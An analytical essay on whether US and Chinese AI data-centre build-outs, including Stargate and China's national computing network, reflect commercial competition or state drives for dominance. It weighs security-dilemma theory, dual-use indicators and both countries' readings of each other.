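# Telling commercial AI investment from a state drive for dominance

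## What has to be told apart

The AI build-out is the construction of data centres, with their chips and power supply, to train and run artificial intelligence. Companies pay for most of it in the United States. In China, companies also invest, alongside state planning that includes a programme to link data centres across the country into one shared supply of compute, the processing capacity that AI models need. Each government has to judge whether the other country's build-out reflects companies seeking customers or a state gathering the means to dominate its rivals.

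Stargate could be judged either a commercial investment or part of a state drive for dominance. It is a data-centre venture of the AI developer OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX, and these four partners provided the equity. At the White House on 21 January 2025, Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, presented it as "a new American company" that would invest at least $500 billion, promised to help it through emergency declarations, and named China as a competitor. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI gives SoftBank responsibility for finance and itself responsibility for operations, and also promises a "strategic capability" for national security. Later that year Xiao (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called Stargate a "large-scale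 national initiative" in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, while acknowledging that the investment commitments were private. The two sides therefore agree about who committed the money but disagree about whether the project is a company's investment or a national initiative.

### Why building can look like arming

A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet able to do that could also raid a foreign coast or cut off a foreign colony, whatever Britain intended.

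Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author expected a British line alone to give Britain a defensive advantage, a Russian line alone to give Russia an offensive one, and two lines to cancel out at considerable expense. The author favoured building but, as Jervis points out, never considered that neither side might build. The author also classed a railway to the same place as defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian.

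Data centres, like railways, are *dual-use*, meaning they can serve both civilian and military ends. Dual-use technologies differ in *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell the civilian use from the military one. A battleship looks quite different from a freighter, but a hall full of processors looks the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or sorting reconnaissance images. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), describes two effects of low distinguishability. A state with aggressive aims can pass off military work as civilian, and a state with peaceful aims has trouble convincing others that its aims are peaceful. An insecure neighbour may then treat the whole technology as military.

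How much this matters depends on what the neighbour thinks it could lose. For AI, the worst case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that some analysts worry very advanced AI could cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent, either by locating and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making possible a missile defence that lets nothing through. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that such a lead is achievable, because its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold.

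But a government can act on the fear before the engineering questions are settled. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is driven above all by how much a state would lose if the other side exploited it, the extreme being its sovereignty. A state that can survive a rival's cheating has time to wait and see, but one that expects its rival's lead to be final may feel that it doesn't, and will read ambiguous signs as threats.

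### What a misreading could cost

A government might mistake a commercial AI boom abroad for a bid for supremacy. According to Kot, a worried state promotes its own technology, tries to hold back the other side's, or does both, and the competition escalates. Patell and Guest add that foreign governments trying to keep pace with the United States might develop and deploy AI more recklessly. In that case, the mistake about motive would lead a country to cut corners on safety when it might have taken more care under less pressure.

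The most extreme possibility is preventive action, an attack meant to stop a rival before it gains its lead. Data centres would be obvious targets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival's decisive gain. The paper gives China's and the United States' nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt that either would attack, but it does not rule an attack out. A government might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's permanent dominance, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate.

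In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for how such pressures might lead to war over AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They also think war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on such AI than as an attempt to prevent one. If they are right, the most likely cause of such a war is not a lagging state that misreads the purpose of a data centre and bombs it out of fear. Haste is a more ordinary consequence of misreading and deserves at least as much attention.

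A rival can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much a state cares about privately owned AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the most advanced American AI sits mainly inside private companies and that Washington has declared no clear posture on protecting it. A foreign government might conclude that it can steal a trained model or sabotage a data centre at acceptable risk, because it expects Washington to treat this as a crime against a business. If Washington instead responded as though someone had attacked the nation, the foreign government's misjudgment would have started a crisis.

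### Three questions that sound like one

"Is it commercial, or is it the state?" runs together at least three questions:

1. Who pays? Somebody loses money if the data centre stands empty.
2. Who directs? Somebody decides where to build, how much, and for which customers.
3. Who could take over the use of the machines? Somebody may be able to change what the chips are running, by law, by contract, by pressure or just by paying.

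The Signal's *The jagged frontier* (2026) describes MGX, one of Stargate's four funders, as an investment firm owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates. Stargate therefore includes state money, though from a third country. A state also doesn't have to seize AI companies by force to use what they build. Patell and Guest point out that the US government might procure highly strategic capabilities from companies that stay independent of it.

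Some hypothetical cases show how the answers can differ. Every data centre in them has the same size, chips and power line, so they all look alike on a satellite photograph.

The state can direct a project that is privately funded. For example, a privately owned firm might borrow from banks to build in a remote province. It would rather build near its customers, but the industry ministry's plan reserves new grid connections for that province and sets the number of processors.

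A wholly state-owned telephone company might build a data centre beside a stock exchange because banks, traders and game studios there pay the highest rents. The ministry that holds its shares asks only for a dividend. The investment is publicly funded, but the company chooses what to build based on customer demand.

Finally, a listed company spends its own profits, picks its own sites and sells to any paying customer. A statute lets the defence ministry requisition the company's computing capacity in a declared emergency. The company is about as commercial as a business gets in who funds and directs it, but in a war the ministry could still choose what its chips run.

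A rival who asked only about ownership would relax about the private firm that builds to the ministry's plan, worry about the state-owned telephone company, and miss the statute that permits a takeover. An analyst looking for a national drive for supremacy should give most weight to direction, while one who fears a sudden decisive advantage should care more about takeover. Takeover is also the hardest to assess, because it concerns what might happen and no set of accounts can settle it. Payment is the easiest to check but is the weakest evidence of how the capacity will be used. It is still some evidence, because a firm that has borrowed heavily has to sell its capacity and cannot keep much of it idle for a government.

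### Kot's indicators

To apply these questions to real companies, one needs signs that an outsider can observe. Kot's thesis lists some. Kot begins by arguing that writers on dual-use technology focus too much on the technology itself. The US government has worried less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's technological rise, and the chips themselves don't explain the difference. Kot therefore adds signs about the company and the country.

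| Level | What to examine | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Inputs, capabilities, use cases, deployment | Ordinary commercial components or sensitive ones such as uranium; general or narrow capabilities; the tasks that users perform; how easily a civilian system transfers to military use |
| Company | Ties to the military | Share of revenue from defence clients; joint projects with military-linked institutions; directors and executives with military careers; membership of military research consortia; military-affiliated shareholders |
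| Company | Ties to the state | State, mixed or private ownership; state influence over board appointments; party organisations inside the firm; special shares with veto rights; subsidies, cheap loans and tax credits; managers with government careers |
| Country | Civil-military integration | A national strategy and a body to coordinate it; military adoption of commercial technology; conversion of defence firms and technology to civilian markets |
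| Country | State-business relations | State planning and industrial policy; state capital in high-tech sectors; state shareholders across the economy; laws that oblige firms to support state aims; agencies with power to interfere in commercial deals |

The technology row comes from Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI. It does little to show whether the build-out is commercial investment or a state drive for dominance, because a large AI data centre is general-purpose in either country. That judgement has to rest mostly on the other rows.

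*Civil-military integration* means combining the civilian and defence industrial bases so that the same technologies, people and facilities serve both. The more integrated they are, the more likely it is that a civilian advance will be put to military use. *State-business relations* concern how far private interests are subordinate to the state's aims, and so how easily a government could press a firm to divert its technology. Kot distinguishes the two because a state-owned enterprise might produce purely commercial goods while a private contractor might produce only weapons, although in China the state owns most prominent defence enterprises.

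Kot describes two poles of state-business relations. In a liberal market economy, firms raise money mainly on global capital markets and answer to shareholders who want returns. In a state-permeated economy, firms rely on internal savings and on loans from national banks, often at preferential rates, and tend to be controlled by people close to the state. Oracle's financing of its infrastructure contract with OpenAI is near the liberal pole. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was relying on share and bond sales and on supplier credit.

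The indicators sort fairly well into payment, direction and takeover, though they were not designed around those categories. Ownership and subsidies help show who pays. Board appointments, vetoes and state planning help show who directs. The indicators for takeover are defence contracts, firms' legal duties, agencies' powers and civil-military integration generally. The invented company with the emergency statute would pass every company-level check, and the problem would appear only in the country rows, which is a good reason to check the country as well.

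Governments tend to move from restricting particular companies to restricting whole countries. In Kot's account, Washington restricts exports to particular firms with military ties, but a restricted firm can resurface under a new identity, and checking who really uses a product is slow and costly. Once officials see such ambiguity as the norm, they write rules for the whole country, which can restrict a firm with no defence revenue regardless of its record.

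The scheme has to apply to both countries, or the comparison means little. Kot used it only to trace how Americans have perceived China, and relied mainly on English-language sources. Most of the indicators work for either country, since one can look for defence customers, former officials in management and tax credits anywhere. Party organisations inside firms have no close American counterpart, so in the US it is fairer to look for other ways the government can influence a company's decisions.

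The indicator about national strategy needs particular care. China has a policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernisation, called *military-civil fusion*, which American commentators treat as anomalous and threatening. But a government may adopt such a policy because its civilian and military sectors are still separate. Kot cites scholarship that finds the security-technology state larger and more mature in the United States than in China, and public and private institutions more deeply mixed in American defence innovation. Kot leaves open which country is more integrated, and a single scale probably could not settle the question.

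The scheme also lists signs without weighting them, so it gives no way to compare subsidies with a government seat on the board. Kot calls the categories ideal types, simplified for analysis, and means them to capture how a country looks from outside, which may differ from how it works. Enough hostility can also make such sorting pointless. The Declaration of London of 1909 divided goods at sea into those used only for war, those with both military and civilian uses, and those unlikely to be used in war. In the world wars, the belligerents dropped these distinctions at once, reasoning that any resource an enemy gained would end up helping its army.

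### Three views of the build-out

One view is that companies are competing for customers and market position, and that talk of national rivalry is largely useful to them as lobbying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives this view some support. It shows AI companies adopting national-security language in their submissions to the US government, and argues that such language makes meaningful regulation very hard to defend.

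Another view is that private spending is a form of state power, because a government that approves the permits, secures the electricity and counts the result as national strength is using the companies for its own ends. Xiao's reading of Stargate as part of a strategy that combines state-led industrial policy with private investment is an example of this view.

The remaining view is that motive matters little, because the machines will do the same work for whoever controls them. The general reason, which Jervis gave long before AI data centres existed, is that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even their later selves, to their present intentions.

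## The view that companies are racing one another

On the commercial view, AI companies spend heavily because other AI companies do, and talk of a contest between the United States and China largely misdescribes that spending. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, has argued this at length. Much of the evidence about Beijing's aims comes from two specialists on China, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who led policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, shares the view only in part because he thinks the two states do compete over AI.

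### The case for a race between companies

The prize in the supposed national race is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that could match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Americans who believe in the race fear that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh replies that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

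Kahl has noticed the same split in how Americans talk. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), an interview with Christopher Chivvis, he said that people in Silicon Valley who are obsessed with winning are mostly thinking about whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI or Meta will win, while people in Washington are thinking about the United States or China.

An American company deciding how many chips to order has most to fear from other American companies, because they can afford to match the order. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, Kahl put American firms' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms' share at around 10 percent. The gap in funding was also wide. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion from its funding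 rounds and stock-market listing together, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

Chinese companies do compete for customers. Kahl thought the best Chinese models were already almost as good as the best American ones for drafting text or writing routine code. Chan reports in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast and cheap. A company that picks a cheaper foreign supplier is doing ordinary trade, so this competition fits the commercial view quite well.

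The Chinese government's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI applications across industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. Sheehan told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

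In Chan's account, Chinese developers race to make models more efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to put AI into physical products such as cars and robots. One reason is policy, and another is that export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for them to match American compute. These limits make the focus on efficiency and adoption weaker evidence of motive, because a country without enough chips for a sprint to AGI would probably favour both whatever its goals.

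Finally, the race story is useful to the companies that tell it. They have used it to seek government contracts, lighter regulation and faster approval of infrastructure. Transformer acknowledges that some of the story's advocates are sincere. The commercial view can be correct even if all of them are, provided the companies would be building anyway. If every Chinese AI developer closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with each other, and on this view they would keep ordering chips at about the same rate.

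Nobody can run that experiment, but the companies' lobbying gives some indirect evidence. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which develops AI models, wants tighter controls because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Both companies invoke the same race but support opposite policies. Sincere people can disagree about how to win, but since the race is used to argue for both policies, it probably isn't what decides which one a company supports.

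### From a Chinese plan to American lobbying

The arms-race story began in July 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. By May 2018 the *AGI Safety Literature Review* was reporting more talk of an AI "arms race", which it described as contrary to expert advice.

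American executives almost immediately used the idea of a race with China to seek government money and argue against restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, adds that one official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained Facebook users' data. He warned that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones.

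Defence contractors used the same warning to argue for a larger military budget. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial AI providers. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

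The Biden years are harder to explain as commercial competition. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, at the expense of the American firms that sold them. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had said in private that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves accept reports that beating China to AGI was a significant motive for US strategy in this period. Transformer traces the belief in a race to a cluster of technology leaders, think tanks and foundations, including Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is Transformer's own main funder. That may explain where officials got the idea, but they still acted on it, so at least one government was behaving as if it were in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024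 a commission that advises Congress on China went further and recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

From 2024 the companies increasingly targeted regulation. When California considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers safety-test their most powerful models before release, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. OpenAI's submission on the administration's AI Action Plan later that year mentioned China more than 30 times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that the submission described a Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. OpenAI cited the rivalry as a reason to speed up data-centre construction, increase the government's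 use of AI and loosen copyright limits on training data.

The story then entered election campaigns. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. It raised over $100 million before the 2026 midterms to back candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would help China pull ahead. In 2026 the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to convince Americans to stop building data centres, which would imply that local opposition to them helps China. Zuckerberg returned to the theme that August in an essay calling for actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

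All this is good evidence that companies have profited from the story, but it cannot show that the story is false. An arms maker has an interest in warning about a neighbour's army, but the neighbour may still have a large one. The case depends much more on what China is doing.

### Does China seek AGI?

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, makes the strongest case against the commercial view's account of China. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that analysts who call Chinese policy practical and application-first have set up a false choice between adoption and frontier research. In his reading, Beijing treats both as mandates, and each supports the other. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research offers control of a technology that China would otherwise have to get from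 abroad.

Johnson follows the idea through a series of official documents and speeches:

- The 2017 plan listed theory for "general" AI among its research subjects.
- In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition.
- In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with support from the city and two national ministries.
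- In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures to pool compute and explore new paths to AGI.
- In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI research programme, and Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.

Some Chinese executives also state their AI ambitions openly. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

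This evidence shows that Chinese public bodies fund AGI research and that a plan's failure to mention AGI doesn't prove indifference to it. The evidence is stronger for cities and research institutes than for the national leadership. Johnson concedes that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term "AGI", and infers from the AI+ initiative's passages on AI agents and foundation models that the initiative "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark. But an official who only wanted better factory software could have written the same passages.

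Counting mentions of AGI in Chinese documents is a poor way to settle the dispute, partly because of translation. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many applications more than a machine that overtakes humanity, so a mention of it may mean less than an American reader supposes. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* also points out that Chinese labs could already be doing work that Silicon Valley would recognise as a step towards AGI without calling it that.

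The kind of AGI China has in mind matters more for interpreting data centres. Zhu Songchun, the director of the Beijing institute, doubts that giving language models ever more compute will produce AGI, and thinks AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. So Johnson's best example of a state-backed AGI project is run by someone who doubts the method that leads American companies to build enormous data centres. China's current Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions only exploring paths to general AI. ChinaTalk expects that even if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build what the American labs are trying to build.

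Beijing's behaviour over chips also supports this view. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes such decisions as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Beijing then limited imports, which Chan attributes to a wish to prioritise domestic chipmakers. A government rushing to build AGI would presumably take every good chip it could get, although one preparing for a long contest might accept a delay to have its own supply.

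The Chinese state may still be competing. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, counts at least five contests with China, including those to bring AI into the economy and national security organisations, and to shape the technology that other countries use. Kahl calls the belief in a single finish line a myth. He expects the United States and China to lead in different fields, and thinks Beijing subsidises AI infrastructure in poorer countries for geopolitical reasons where companies would not invest by themselves. If so, some of China's spending abroad serves state rivalry, even if no one in Beijing is trying to win a race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strong against the claim that China has organised a crash programme for AGI, but it doesn't justify dismissing these other contests.

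### Has Beijing centralised compute?

Alongside Sheehan's comments, Transformer added that a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need a concerted move to centralise compute, and that the Chinese government had not made one, whatever officials wrote.

That claim no longer holds as it stands. The month before the article appeared, a top-level decision formalised the national computing network. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform connecting 31 provincial-level regions to "centrally pool" the country's computing resources. In June, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported a draft plan for linked data centres, most of which state telecom firms would operate.

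Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objected that officials had given the same total in January 2025, and that it was small for a five-year programme. This makes the plan look less like a sudden decision to race, but it also means Beijing had announced a large linked network well over a year before anyone wrote that it had made no concerted move.

But pooling compute is different from concentrating it on AGI. Training a leading model ties up a very large number of closely linked chips for one developer. The Chinese platform is a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, and China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) compares using it to flipping a light switch. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and have reason to make the network sound harmless. However, Kendra Schaefer, an outside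 analyst at Trivium, gives a similar explanation in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. She says China is short of advanced chips and wants to get more work out of the ones it has.

Sheehan and others who doubt that China is racing can still point out that no one has shown Beijing reserving the network for a single AGI project, but they can no longer cite a lack of central coordination as evidence. A scheduler that shares chips among thousands of firms today could later give one of them priority, and an outsider might not notice for some time.

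### How a sales pitch could come true

Schaefer's explanation also suggests how belief in a race could help create one. Fear of losing to China led Washington to restrict chip exports. The shortage of chips then gave Beijing a reason to pool compute nationally. An American official who already believes in the race can now see a state-planned computing network as proof of it, though American policy supplied part of the motive.

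As early as April 2019, an article in Foreign Affairs warned that the perception of a race, more than falling behind in one, would push countries to rush unsafe AI systems into use. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race for lasting dominance could become self-fulfilling. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told the American scholar Samm Sacks that the new US AI Action Plan, with its talk of dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If they lose that argument, officials who want China to race will face less opposition.

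*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats Stargate, a data-centre project in the United States, as a case in which stories about AGI and national competition led to the construction of physical infrastructure. Stargate's partners may have wanted only customers and profits, but a Chinese planner still has to respond to the data centres and to the US president who presented them as an answer to China.

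*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that this has not yet gone very far, since neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. If the story is the main cause, more accurate reporting on Chinese policy could do a lot of good. Kahl is less hopeful. He thinks the race is "baked in" to competition between states and between very rich companies, and so would be hard to stop. Jervis's security dilemma gives Kahl some support, because two insecure states can frighten each other without lobbyists. But a state has less to fear if it knows its rival is mostly building chatbots for paying customers, and the lobbying makes that harder to see.

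If governments began to direct the spending, the commercial view's central claim about the present would no longer hold, because competition for customers would not explain where the data centres went, how big they were or whom they served. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, judges that federal policy in the United States has already moved some way from the market towards state influence over the whole AI industry, mainly in the name of beating China. But a government can influence companies without directing them, for example by speeding up permits because they asked for them. It starts to direct them when it gets them to build something they would not otherwise have built, or to turn away customers they would have served.

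Past that point, a foreign government would be right to treat the build-out as a national programme, even if the programme had started as a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh could still be right about how it began, and competition between firms could still explain the decisions companies still made for themselves.

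## The view that private spending is state power

American companies might keep building data centres at the same rate if China did not exist, but Chinese planners still have to judge how much those data centres strengthen the United States. On the view that private spending is state power, they strengthen it a great deal, whoever paid for them. A government can buy what its companies make, license or forbid their exports and, in an emergency, compel them to help. Foreign governments have much less power over those companies, so a company's success strengthens its own country more than it strengthens others.

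People who hold this view make two claims that need different evidence. The first, about capability, is that a government could draw on what its companies build, whatever the companies intend. The second, about a plan, is that the government is using the companies to dominate its rivals. Military planners have long counted a neighbour's shipyards and steel mills as part of its strength in war without assuming that the neighbour built them to start a war.

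### How Chinese scholars read American companies

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who called Stargate a national initiative, treated it and other companies' spending as one upgrade that would give the United States a "high-capacity national computation network". Meta had announced $65 billion of investment for 2025, Microsoft had committed $40 billion, and the property group DAMAC had pledged data centres in eight states. But neither Meta nor Microsoft had put equity into Stargate, and DAMAC is from Dubai. Xiao Qian's phrase is also very close to the name of China's own state-planned network, and may come naturally to someone who knows that system well.

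Xiao Qian saw a state strategy for several reasons. The Trump administration was loosening environmental rules for data centres and offering financial incentives and land. Technology investors, including David Sacks, had taken government posts, and Sacks played a central part in drafting the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan also proposed that the Pentagon work with cloud companies to secure access to their resources in a major conflict.

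These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Quick permits and cheap land show that Washington wants the data centres, but companies may want them more. The presence of investors in government could mean the industry is directing the state. The Pentagon proposal is the most relevant to capability, since it concerns what the armed forces could do with machines they don't own. Xiao Qian also credits Trump's "vigorous promotion" with the surge of private capital, but on the commercial view most of that money would have come anyway.

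Li and Yang (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had published a harsher reading that April in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, a study of Stargate's challenges and lessons for China. The study was part of a project commissioned by the science ministry. Although they knew that Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank were to provide the money, they described Stargate as a long-term strategic plan to keep the United States ahead. By their account, it aims at AGI, explicitly seeks to compete with China, and gives AI projects the same priority as defence projects.

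Li and Yang also attribute to Stargate policies that no company could carry out, such as laws on data protection, screening of foreign investment and limits on foreigners' seats on company boards. They seem to treat much of American technology policy as part of a single project. For example, they name tighter export controls as one of Stargate's most direct risks to China, and cite chip rules of 13 January 2025. But the Biden administration issued those rules eight days before the White House announced Stargate, and Trump scrapped them in May.

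They saw in Stargate the principle of "concentrating strength to accomplish big things", a slogan Chinese leaders use about their own system. They therefore urged Beijing to borrow the model by pooling the resources of government, companies and universities, and to continue *East Data, West Compute*, its programme for spreading data centres across the country. If Beijing took the advice, Americans would see a state-led campaign in China and might never learn that its advocates thought they were copying the United States.

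Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has studied the relationship between Washington and the companies more closely. In *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), Cai and Wang (2026) argue that earlier presidents treated AI as a tool for national development, while Trump's second administration treats it as part of national power and of the president's own power. Biden's officials had seen companies mainly as something to regulate, while Trump's want them to help carry out strategy. Cai and Wang describe Stargate as a bargain in which companies invest $500 billion and the government supplies land approvals, secure energy, diplomatic support and favourable policy. But they also say that both sides invest jointly and share the risk, which doesn't fit well with their description of companies providing the money.

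They also discuss the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. They cite an analysis from Fudan that called it a "national mobilisation" for the AI era and compared it with the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. Because a government department runs the mission, one can call it state strategy without guessing what any company wants. For the same reason, it reveals little about why Meta or Microsoft builds data centres.

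Cai and Wang's best evidence that private AI adds to state power comes from the armed forces. They say the US military used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence and target selection in its 2026 operations against Venezuela and in the Middle East. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for work on its most secret networks. During Trump's first term, Google had given up a Pentagon project called Maven after employees protested.

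But not all the companies have complied. In March 2026 Anthropic opposed the use of its products in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from using its technology on related projects. Cai and Wang take this as proof that the administration puts power first. It is also evidence that an American company can refuse its government, even if it is punished for doing so. The government would not have needed to punish Anthropic if it already commanded American companies.

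Cai described a more even relationship that August in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai news site Guancha.cn. Washington needs the companies' models, chips, cloud platforms and engineers, while the companies need permits, research money, contracts, export licences and protection in foreign markets. Cai called this mutual dependence and mutual constraint, and attributed the companies' disagreements to their business models. Nvidia, for instance, worries about losing Chinese revenue, while start-ups worry about rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Cai nevertheless saw a stable consensus among them that China is America's main rival in AI, so the domestic debate is only about how to compete and how much to sacrifice in doing so.

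Cai also cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put American private investment in AI in 2025 at about 23 times China's. Cai warned against treating this as the gap between the two countries, because it leaves out Chinese government funds and public infrastructure. The figure can also overstate the American government's power. A dollar that Microsoft spends on serving a foreign bank counts fully towards the American total, but it adds to the government's power only to the extent that the government could redirect the machines.

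Other Chinese authors almost automatically count companies as part of national strength. A writer in Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, included corporate innovation and venture capital in the system behind American "technological hegemony". Liu and Li (2024), two scholars in Shanghai, wrote in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a study of AI in American military strategy, that the Pentagon promotes the fusion of military and civilian industry and technology, a complaint American officials also make about China.

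Xiao Qian, Li and Yang, and Cai and Wang all leave out the possibility that American investors have simply overspent. The omission matters because a Chinese official who thought the data centre spending was a bubble could wait for it to burst, but one who sees a national strategy has a reason to match it.

### How American analysts read Chinese companies

In May 2025 Strider Technologies, an American intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published a joint study of Chinese data centres. Antonio-Vila (2025), in *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge*, reported the study's conclusion that China was running a state-directed campaign to dominate AI worldwide. The study counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Greg Levesque, Strider's chief executive, said that China saw an "existential race", and Ylli Bajraktari,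 the think tank's head, said that China and the United States were in a zero-sum game.

The count is decent evidence of scale, although it mixes finished buildings with announcements. It is much weaker evidence of a plan to dominate, because a provincial government hoping for jobs or a cloud company hoping for customers could have put up the same buildings. Levesque and Bajraktari made claims about what Chinese leaders think. Sheehan and Chan, who have studied Beijing's aims, doubt that Beijing is racing to build AGI at all.

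The study also called for a "whole-of-nation" American response, and Levesque said industry had to be part of the national security strategy. Li and Yang, writing in Beijing a month earlier, had already concluded that American industry was part of a US national security strategy. Each pair of analysts thought the other country had organised its companies behind the state, and each recommended that their own country do the same.

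Johnson describes more specifically how Chinese companies might fit into a state strategy. In what Beijing calls the "new national system", the state builds compute centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to use breakthroughs at scale. But these companies would want to sell new AI products at scale anyway. To show that the state was directing them, Johnson would need a case in which a company gave up profitable business because officials wanted something else.

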